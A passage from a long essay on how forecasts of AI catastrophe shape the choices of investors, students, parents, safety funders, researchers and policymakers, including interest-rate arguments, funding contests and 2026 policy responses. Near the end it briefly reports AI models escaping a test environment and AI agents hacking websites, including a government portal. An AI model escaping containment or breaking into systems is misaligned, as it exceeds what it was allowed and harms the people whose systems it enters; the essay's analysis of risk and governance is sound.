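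Investors who expect a catastrophe and bet that share prices will fall could go bankrupt first, because AI could make shares soar until shortly before it happens. If prices collapsed only once people were dying, there would be little time to spend the winnings.

Still, if many people expected either extinction or abundance and saved less, interest rates should rise, because borrowers would have to offer more to attract the remaining savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this to estimate what investors believe about AI. A common formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

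r = ρ + h + γg.

Here ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of spending per person, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With 1% impatience, 2% growth, γ equal to 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. A 6.7% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to almost 10%. If AI instead raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

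In a forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either such a transformation was unlikely in that time or investors had badly underestimated it. Someone who believes the second explanation can bet against long-term bonds. The bet could pay off while everyone is still alive, because the bonds would lose value well before a transformation arrived if other investors came to expect one.

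Chow and colleagues test the connection between growth and interest rates with data from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The researchers admit that this is only a correlation between overlapping periods, so they also looked at changes in growth expectations, including those that followed new patents. They found a clear link, but ordinary changes in growth are a small fraction of the change AI might bring.

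Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" includes new and better goods as well as more of the same ones. If a future treatment could add 20 healthy years to your life, a dollar saved for it might be worth more to you than a dollar spent now, and you would want to save more.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives another reason to save. If AI takes over people's jobs and the income goes to whoever controls the AI, households may compete to be rich when that happens. In his main scenarios, short-term interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. A jump in interest rates therefore wouldn't show that savers had become fatalistic, because this competition could also cause one.

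*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) argues that beliefs about AI should affect even US government bonds, which have no direct connection to it. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for this effect in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and found that long-term interest rates tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, as if investors now expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely.

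All of this is better evidence of investors' expectations of growth than of their fear of extinction. The extinction half of the argument depends on frightened people saving less, and only Soares and Krueger, among Business Insider's six researchers, clearly fit that pattern.

### Whether to finish a degree

In August 2025 Forbes reported that a few students had left Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) because of AI. Alice Blair, who had started at MIT in 2023, feared that she might not live to graduate and took a job as a writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both left for jobs in AI safety, so their choices show little about what a student without such an offer would do.

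Nikola Jurković, who had worked on AI safety as a Harvard student, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career, each year spent in college shortens an already short career by a year.

An early end to human work can be a better reason to leave a degree than a high p(doom), as an invented example shows. Suppose finishing a free degree takes three years, during which the student could have earned $40,000 a year, and then adds $20,000 a year to their salary for 40 years. With a 50% chance of extinction every decade, the student gives up about $112,000 on average and gains about $227,000, so the degree is still worth finishing. But if there is no risk of extinction and AI makes the degree worthless five years after graduation, the student gives up $120,000 to gain $100,000.

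Barak expects people, "especially smart and caring ones", to be needed for at least several decades, and calls the future a marathon rather than a sprint.

There is better evidence on how expecting to die young affects education. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2013), Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness that usually appears in middle age. People who learned they carried the mutation completed less education and job training than people who learned they didn't. Some carriers found out from early symptoms, which could have disrupted their studies directly. A genetic diagnosis is also much more certain than a forecast about AI, and it doesn't change the job market or the rest of the world.

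Many students worry about AI, though usually not only about extinction. In a survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates published in 2024, half feared that AI would harm their job prospects, and 40% thought the risk of extinction deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The survey didn't measure how many students changed their plans.

A student who is unsure about dropping out can often take a leave of absence instead, and go back if the job disappoints or the forecast changes. A student who stays can choose courses they would be glad to have taken even if no career followed.

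### Whether to have children

According to Ημέρα, Krueger has chosen not to have children. The newspaper presents this as one of the ways his fears have shaped his life, along with turning down lucrative technology jobs. It doesn't explain whether he was thinking of the child, the time parenthood would take from his work, or both.

Julia Wise, who works in the effective altruism movement, wrote about having children under short AI timelines in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024). She mentions a friend whose parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether the risk of nuclear war made it wrong to have a child. The priest said no, and they went on to have the friend. Wise thinks a reasonably happy life is better than no life, even if it ends early. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humanity doesn't last much longer.

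Her argument assumes that death is the worst that could happen. She admits that she hasn't decided what to think about futures in which people survive but suffer terribly, and suggests that undecided readers think harder about them. Someone could also accept her view of the child's life and still feel unable to bear the fear of losing a child. She thinks people could reasonably prioritise either their family or their contribution through work, but that it would damage a field if people came to see forgoing children as a sign of dedication.

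Wise was also unsure how to raise children. She compared preparing them for conventional careers to training a blacksmith in 1750, shortly before the factories came. But factories took a long time to replace blacksmiths, so parents who stopped teaching the trade in 1750 would have stopped too early. She didn't want to leave her own children unprepared for a normal future by wrongly expecting a strange one.

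In *Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Mowshowitz tells people who would otherwise want children to have them, because children make life better even if the world then ends. He also recommends that people save most of what they normally would and avoid debts that would ruin them if life went on as normal. Someone with large debts due in 2030 would also have a reason to hope that the forecast was right, which would make it harder to judge the forecast fairly.

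Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of people about AI and parenthood, so the nearest evidence concerns other fears. In a 2021 study by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, 39% of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. In a 2024 Pew Research Center study of childless Americans under 50 who didn't expect to have children, 38% said concern about the state of the world was a major reason, but 57% said they just didn't want any.

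People's stated reasons and intentions don't establish how many children they will have, and many who hesitate in their early twenties will become parents later. Americans had unusually many children in the 1950s, while schools were teaching pupils to hide under their desks in a nuclear attack. Prosperity may have hidden some effect of fear on births, but the fear didn't stop most couples from having children.

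### Choices for both futures

Many of these people prefer choices they could tolerate whether or not the catastrophe comes. Gleave could live with either outcome of his investments, and a student on leave could go back to university. Someone who empties their pension at 40, however, would lack those savings in retirement if the catastrophe didn't come.

The rule also suggests being most careful with choices that people can't reverse. A person who saves too much can spend the money later, unless a catastrophe happens first. Having a child is permanent, but a couple who wait for clearer forecasts may become unable to have one, because fertility declines with age. It is harder to say whether lost savings are reversible, because people can normally work longer to replace them, but not if AI has taken their jobs.

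Jurković's argument counts against the rule, because keeping options open takes time, and a person with short timelines may not have much. A plan that is tolerable in both futures can also be far from the best plan for the one they consider most likely. At a 10% chance of survival, the optimal choice in the two-period model is to keep only 9% of one's money, so someone who keeps 40% to feel safe gives up a lot of present enjoyment.

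Outsiders can't work out someone's p(doom) from their pension, because a person can expect extinction within a century and still save for the decades before it without contradicting themselves. Even so, a cautious life can make a high p(doom) look insincere, and Caplan and the economist Tyler Cowen have challenged pessimists to bet on their beliefs.

A different objection is that living in a way that makes sense in both futures does nothing to bring about the better one. In a 1948 essay, C.S. Lewis wrote that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people doing ordinary things such as playing tennis, not cowering in fear. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares referred to the essay in a podcast interview in October but changed the ending: "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties."

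## How AI safety researchers and funders change their work

Funders use forecasts of AI catastrophe to decide how much to spend on AI safety, and researchers use them to decide what to work on or whether to leave their employer.

### Two contests to change a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its estimates about AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) explained that AI was one of the fund's top priorities, but that this depended on difficult judgements that outsiders had hardly examined. They said better answers could change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. The table shows how far an essay had to move each estimate to win.

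| Question | Fund's estimate | Wins $500,000 | Wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The estimates were Nick Beckstead's own, and he called them fair betting odds, not the output of a detailed model. His description of his AGI forecast implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, so the 15% in the first row corresponds to an overall risk of about 6%.

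The fund didn't say how its spending would change if an essay succeeded, and the probability alone couldn't determine that. On the logistic curve, a small amount of effort achieves about 78% more at a risk of 35% than at 15%, but only 47% more at 75% than at 15%. An essay that raised the estimate to just over 75% would have won three times as much as one that raised it to 35%, but it would have given the fund a weaker reason to spend more. It might have given the fund a better reason to pay for different work.

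A commenter on Beckstead's announcement pointed out that the large prizes didn't cover arguments about how much alignment would cost to solve. The commenter argued that persuading the fund that the risk was 1.5% instead of 15% would be very hard, while persuading it that alignment would cost ten times as much might be easier and would reduce the value of each dollar just as much. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with questions it could judge fairly cleanly.

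FTX filed for bankruptcy that November and the fund's staff resigned, so nobody found out what the fund would have done with a winning essay. Beckstead told entrants that they would very probably not be paid.

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller replacement contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Its anonymous employees judged the essays. According to Open Philanthropy (2023), the judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for the chance of AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Unlike the earlier contest, this one had no thresholds. Two-thirds of an essay's marks depended on how far it changed the judges' beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

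The philosopher David Thorstad wanted outside judges because like-minded groups tend to reinforce what they already believe. An organiser shared his worry about groupthink but replied that outsiders would find it harder to represent Open Philanthropy's point of view.

The contest attracted 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists two first prizes. One went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for their argument from low interest rates, and the other to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly advance beyond its alignment. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its own view of AI.

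Most of the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, so a reader asked how much less worried Open Philanthropy had become. Schukraft replied that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton", and that a search for the best challenges would naturally favour sceptics. Another reader wanted him to add this to the announcement, which looked to many people as if a major funder were relaxing at the worst possible time. Schukraft didn't say whether any grant had changed. He said elsewhere that Open Philanthropy had no official view on timelines or p(doom), although its estimates of what a grant would achieve depended heavily on such assumptions.

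Yudkowsky thinks that low estimates controlled funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that two reports represented its outlook and would affect the chances of a grant for MIRI, his own organisation. One report gave a median date for AGI about 30 years away, and the other put the risk at about 5%. He asked readers to correct him. The philosopher Toby Ord disputed part of the charge about Oxford researchers, eight of whom had given a median date of 2034 in a 2017 exercise. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which advisers close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared other people would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. Yudkowsky's and the commenter's accounts rely on memories of private conversations,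 and MIRI had wanted the grants.

### When to spend the money

Funders also have to decide how fast to spend. Savings earn interest, but are little use if AGI arrives before anyone spends them. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder who controls all the money available for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder divides the money between research, influence over how companies develop AI, and savings.

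More spending produces more research and influence, but with sharply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget makes research grow only 23% faster. Research and influence together determine a level of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives at time t, the probability that it goes well is

Q(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is the logistic curve again. S₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. Because the funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, the model weights Q(t) by p(t), the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. It also applies a discount rate δ, set at 2% a year, for other disasters that would make the work useless. The best schedule maximises

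U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−δt) dt.

The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. It gives a range where Cook and Corlouer report more than one figure.

| Median date for AGI | Alignment is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

In a later extension of the model, "easy", "medium" and "hard" meant a 25%, 10% or 4% chance that AGI would go well if it arrived that year. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was actually spending at most 3% a year.

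Pessimism about alignment makes the funder spend faster if AGI is close and more slowly if it is distant. This is probably because a little spending achieves almost nothing when the problem is hard. A funder with decades to wait can let the money grow until there is enough to make a substantial difference, but one who expects AGI in eight years doesn't have time to do that.

The benefit of timing spending well also depends on when AGI is expected and how hard alignment is. Compared with always spending 4% a year, the best schedule gives a relative increase in the chance of success of 39% if AGI is expected in 2030 and alignment is moderately difficult, but less than 2% if AGI is expected in 2050 and alignment is hard.

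Small changes of opinion about timelines hardly matter either. In the extension, Cook imagined a funder who was unsure whether the median date for AGI was 2027 or 2039. Changing the probability of the earlier date by less than 10 percentage points brought almost no benefit. A funder can therefore reasonably keep the same budget after reading a slightly more alarming forecast.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent only five minutes thinking about some of them. It poorly represents research outside the funder's control, which Cook and Corlouer call its biggest weakness, and it assumes that no amount of spending can delay AGI. It also assumes that the money grows smoothly, but more than half of the wealth they used to estimate the available funds belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which went bankrupt less than three weeks after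 they published.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model, in which the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI is close. The model's creator said it was wrong but might still be useful. Both models give some support to spending faster when timelines are short, but their recommended rates differ too much to be used for setting a budget.

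Timelines also affect which projects are worth funding. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if AGI is close, while building an AI safety community in China is more valuable if AGI is distant. But building that community will probably take a long time, so funders can't wait until they are sure that AGI is distant before they start.

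### What 59 leaders wanted to fund

The 59 leaders and thinkers who answered the February 2026 survey were about to attend a summit on threats to humanity's survival. Their median p(doom) was 25%, but individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. The middle half of answers for the 50% date fell between 2031 and 2036. Only 22% of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, but 73% did for 2035.

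People who expected AGI sooner tended to think catastrophe more likely, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

Respondents also rated whether each problem should get more or fewer resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They most wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, which scored +0.78. Work on making the future better, beyond survival, scored +0.51, and preventing a takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. People whose 50% date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards less.

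Only 15% of respondents picked technical AI safety research when choosing up to three fields that needed significantly more money or staff, placing it tenth out of 14. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

These leaders may still have been worried about misaligned AI. The question was about changes to current spending, and a person can think a problem extremely important but already better funded than others. One respondent explained that all the problems deserved much more support, so the answers mainly reflected which ones people were neglecting. A critic of the survey suspected that people had read the question in different ways. Some may have asked for more spending on every problem, while others may have assumed a fixed budget.

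The same critic complained that the organisers had invited people who largely agreed with one another and had given them memos, which were widely read, arguing for more work on human power grabs. The guests' agreement in the survey could then, the critic argued, be presented as the view of the whole field. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, though the organiser lacked full data to confirm this, and that guests' votes had later decided which memos were prominent.

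Another commenter named five groups, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning researchers, that were outside the circle the organisers mainly drew on. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. The survey is useful evidence of what one influential network wants to fund, but people from the missing groups might have ranked the priorities very differently.

### MIRI's move into policy

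MIRI has changed direction several times after revising its views. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme that relied heavily on engineering. By December 2020, Soares had concluded that the programme had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for something better. In 2023 it turned to policy and public communication to pursue an international halt, and made research a lower priority.

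MIRI turned to policy work partly because it despaired of research and partly because the public and policymakers were more receptive than it had expected. At a forum in the United States Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. If politicians had shown no interest, MIRI's pessimism about alignment might have left it with nothing it thought worth trying.

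Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed. She thought research was still MIRI's main strength and that the institute should focus on technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation.

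One commenter questioned the pessimism, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. Many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists had likewise spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, before Einstein's theory made it unnecessary. The commenter feared that hopelessness would discourage people from trying anything new. A forecast that nobody will solve alignment in time could help bring about that outcome if it led enough researchers to leave for policy work, unless that work gave the remaining researchers more time.

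### Resigning from an AI company

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI for about three years and had moved to Anthropic only that May, reportedly because he thought it more open about safety. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he considered switching to a safety job at Anthropic but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race." Hubinger backed his warning and, Fortune reported, added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger nevertheless stayed at Anthropic, much as Nanda has stayed at Google DeepMind.

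Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees must stay for six before they own any. Ten weeks after he resigned, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could also make him rich. At Stanford University in November, he called them "blood money" but added that he liked money, and people ridiculed him online. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he then promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, without naming any.

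The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Coxon had also called on other staff to rethink their work. On 5 October he told New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). By November he was planning to join a non-profit. Like MIRI, he had lost hope in technical work. He would have liked to do safety research but didn't think there was enough time left, and he now believed that only political action would slow the companies down.

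Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. Leike continued his research at Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company that aims to build superintelligence safely. People who leave an AI company over safety may therefore end up helping its competitors.

Coxon was less senior than any of these three, but his warning drew far more views. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million views in two days. Coxon's post had passed 115 million views by 9 September.

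Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing. Americans had turned against data centres earlier that year, partly over electricity bills, so many were receptive to criticism of AI companies. Coxon's post may also have set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

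It is also unclear how many people in the industry acted on Coxon's appeal. Several current and former employees voiced similar concerns after he resigned, and more than 1,100 had already signed an open letter in July about slowing development. But people can sign a letter without leaving their jobs, and nobody seems to have counted how many of his colleagues resigned after he did.

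## How policymakers use alarming and reassuring forecasts

Officials who hear a warning like Coxon's can act on it, for instance by requiring safety tests. They can also cite a more reassuring forecast as a reason to wait, as two White House advisers did after GPT-5 disappointed its users. Or they can reply that nobody can stop AI, so there is no point in trying.

That reply is fatalism about policy, and officials can give it whatever their p(doom).

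### The belief that nobody can stop AI

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, described people who feared extinction from AI but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade anyone not to build a dangerous superintelligence. They had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good one. Grace thought they were holding the two plans to different standards.

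Her main evidence is that societies often hold back valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics:

- American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Biologists agreed to a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and then wrote rules for them.
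- Hardly any country has pursued human cloning or the genetic editing of babies, even without an explicit agreement between them. When a scientist edited babies in China, the authorities imprisoned him.

These cases show that a profitable technology doesn't always arrive as fast as it could, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Editing embryos would take a generation to give a country any advantage, whereas a better AI model can earn money or find flaws in an enemy's software within months. Many of the restraints also only delayed a technology, and the vaccine ban may have led to deaths.

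Grace would answer that a delay is still worth something. She suspects that people see no value in a delay that can't last for ever or a rule that misses one dangerous project.

### The reply that rivals will not stop

Many people object that if one country slows down, its rivals will go ahead. Grace examined this with a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build a weapon, which costs 1 unit. If only one builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whether or not the other builds.

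She then supposed that if either player builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, a loss of 10 units for each player. A player who expects the other to hold back now does better by holding back too (0 instead of −1). A player who expects the other to build still does better by building (−6 instead of −10).

Extinction is presumably much worse than losing a contest, so suppose that it costs each player 100 units. Let d be the chance that building causes extinction. Compared with holding back, building then gains a player 9 − 110d units if the rival holds back and 9 − 10d if the rival builds. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

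q > (9 − 10d)/(100d).

| Chance that building causes extinction | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 1% | Building is better even if the rival is certain to hold back |
| 5% | The same |
| 10% | Over 80% |
| 25% | Over 26% |
| 50% | Over 8% |
| Over 90% | Holding back is better whatever the rival does |

In this game, an official who thinks the risk is below 1%, as the superforecasters did, should race regardless of what China does. An official who accepts the AI safety leaders' median estimate of 25% should hold back if there is even a one in three chance that China will hold back too.

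The payoffs are invented, as Grace says hers are, and the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. But it shows that "our rivals will not stop" is partly a claim about what the rivals believe. If Chinese leaders put the risk at 1%, they would build regardless of what Americans did, and if they put it at 25%, they might not. A forecast that convinced only one government would therefore achieve much less than one that convinced both.

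Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, unsafe AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival put no effort into safety. A player still did best by putting all their effort into safety, because half the benefit of that work passed to the rival. With other plausible inputs, racing can be the better choice.

She pointed out that if fear of China is all that stops the United States from passing laws, China could propose that both countries slow down. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Xi Jinping told President Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should coordinate to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he didn't propose a slowdown. A researcher at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*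 that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

Trump's position sounds fatalistic at times. A Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), summarises him as saying that nobody can put the brakes on AI. But in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, he opposes anything that would "control and stifle" the technology and says "we won't allow that to happen". If he promises to block regulation, he presumably thinks it could work. His government also restricts China's access to advanced chips, which makes sense only if governments can slow AI down.

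His policy therefore reflects a choice to race more than a belief that racing is unavoidable. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes his reason: "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, had already argued that the AI itself may win such a race.

Local politics has slowed the AI industry for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Lichtenberg reports that opposition from residents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them that summer.

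### The 2023 extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement included no probability or specific policy proposal, so officials could agree with it while supporting almost any policy.

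Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded the next day that his government was looking at the issue "very carefully". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address that September and called for an international panel of experts on AI.

In October, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute that would test advanced models, and quoted the warning to justify this research. In the same speech, he justified not rushing to regulate AI in Britain by telling listeners not to lose sleep over the risk and noting that some experts thought it would never happen.

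Quoting a statement doesn't show that it changed a policy. Britain had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, and Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement appeared. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021.

The statement may have had more influence on the AI summit that Britain hosted that November. Sunak announced the summit about a week after the statement came out, which is so soon that officials may already have been planning it. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

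President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given Biden more to worry about. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### What moved local officials

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 a year later. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

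Fear may explain only part of this. The main analysis found no significant change in officials' expectations about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 on matters such as jobs, surveillance and the chance of a great-power war. But on a separate question about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100, the share expecting harm rose from 35% to 55%. When Hatz and colleagues treated "don't know" answers as missing instead of neutral, they also found that officials expected fewer benefits than the year before.

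Different people answered each year, so the survey can't show whether the officials who became more worried were the ones who came to favour regulation. Press coverage or signals from party leaders could have increased support for regulation without changing anyone's forecast. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May 2023, during the second round, which ran through May and June. Comparing officials who replied before and after that date would be a rough test of the statement's effect.

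The survey also included an experiment. Before judging AI's effect up to 2100, some officials read a reminder that children born in their community today might still be alive then. The reminder made no significant difference to their judgments. It contained no forecast, so the result shows only that prompting officials to think about the distant future isn't enough to alarm them.

About half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which may leave them dependent on whoever briefs them. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) tested two kinds of briefing by emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Stories about AI's effects on society attracted as much interest as expert information, measured by clicks and webinar attendance, not votes. If this also holds for stories about extinction,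 a dramatic resignation may get a legislator's attention as easily as a careful forecast.

### Warnings and responses in 2026

In July 2026, AI company employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. In September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Hinton briefed Congress.

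Some politicians responded within about two days of Coxon's resignation. Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier attacked AI regulation as a burden on a normal industry, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. VOA reports that in November Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared a warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

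The Trump administration chose milder measures. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising internal controls, outside auditors and independent committees to check compliance. Trump called it morally binding. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

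The signatories met officials again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date. None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI.

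The White House also said after the meeting that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Officials were adding precautions at the same time, so reassurance is not always an argument for waiting.

Talks with China followed a similar course. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two presidents agreed in September on a way to communicate about AI safety. Before they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected "globalist regulation". Afterwards, he said he would accept "reasonable" rules if they didn't "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

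The next day his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Such a commitment would restrict how armies use AI but wouldn't limit the power of the systems companies build. In the same interview, Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead."

### Forecasts and incidents in the same months

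The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents happened in the same months as these warnings, so the timing can't show that the warnings led to the accord. Some of the warnings were reactions to incidents. The employees published their letter after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment. OpenAI's agents also hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and Daily Sabah reports that other companies then disclosed similar incidents.

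Most of the administration's requests fit the incidents better than the forecasts. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that told companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The channel with China is for urgent messages about incidents. The accord's controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". An official acting on a 10% chance of extinction would have had reason to go further and slow development, as the employees had suggested.

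The forecasts may still have mattered, because they affect how people interpret an incident. An official who had never heard of extinction risk might treat a break-in by AI agents as an ordinary security failure, while one who had just read Hubinger's estimate might see it as an early sign that humans were losing control. In that case, neither the forecast nor the break-in would have been enough alone.

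Politicians also had to consider voters. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents disliked the rapid building of data centres, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices.

In 2023, leaders responded to the extinction statement even though no AI agents had carried out attacks like those of 2026. This suggests that warnings can lead to summits and research institutes without a disaster. The comparison is only partial, because ChatGPT was six months old at the time and the technology itself had startled many officials.

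Dated drafts of the accord would be better evidence, because they would show which events came before the clause requiring outside auditors. If the clause first appeared in August, the attack on Hugging Face in July could have led to it, but Coxon's resignation in September couldn't have. A June draft containing the clause would rule out both. Briefing notes would show whether staff gave their superiors a probability of extinction, a description of the attack, or both.

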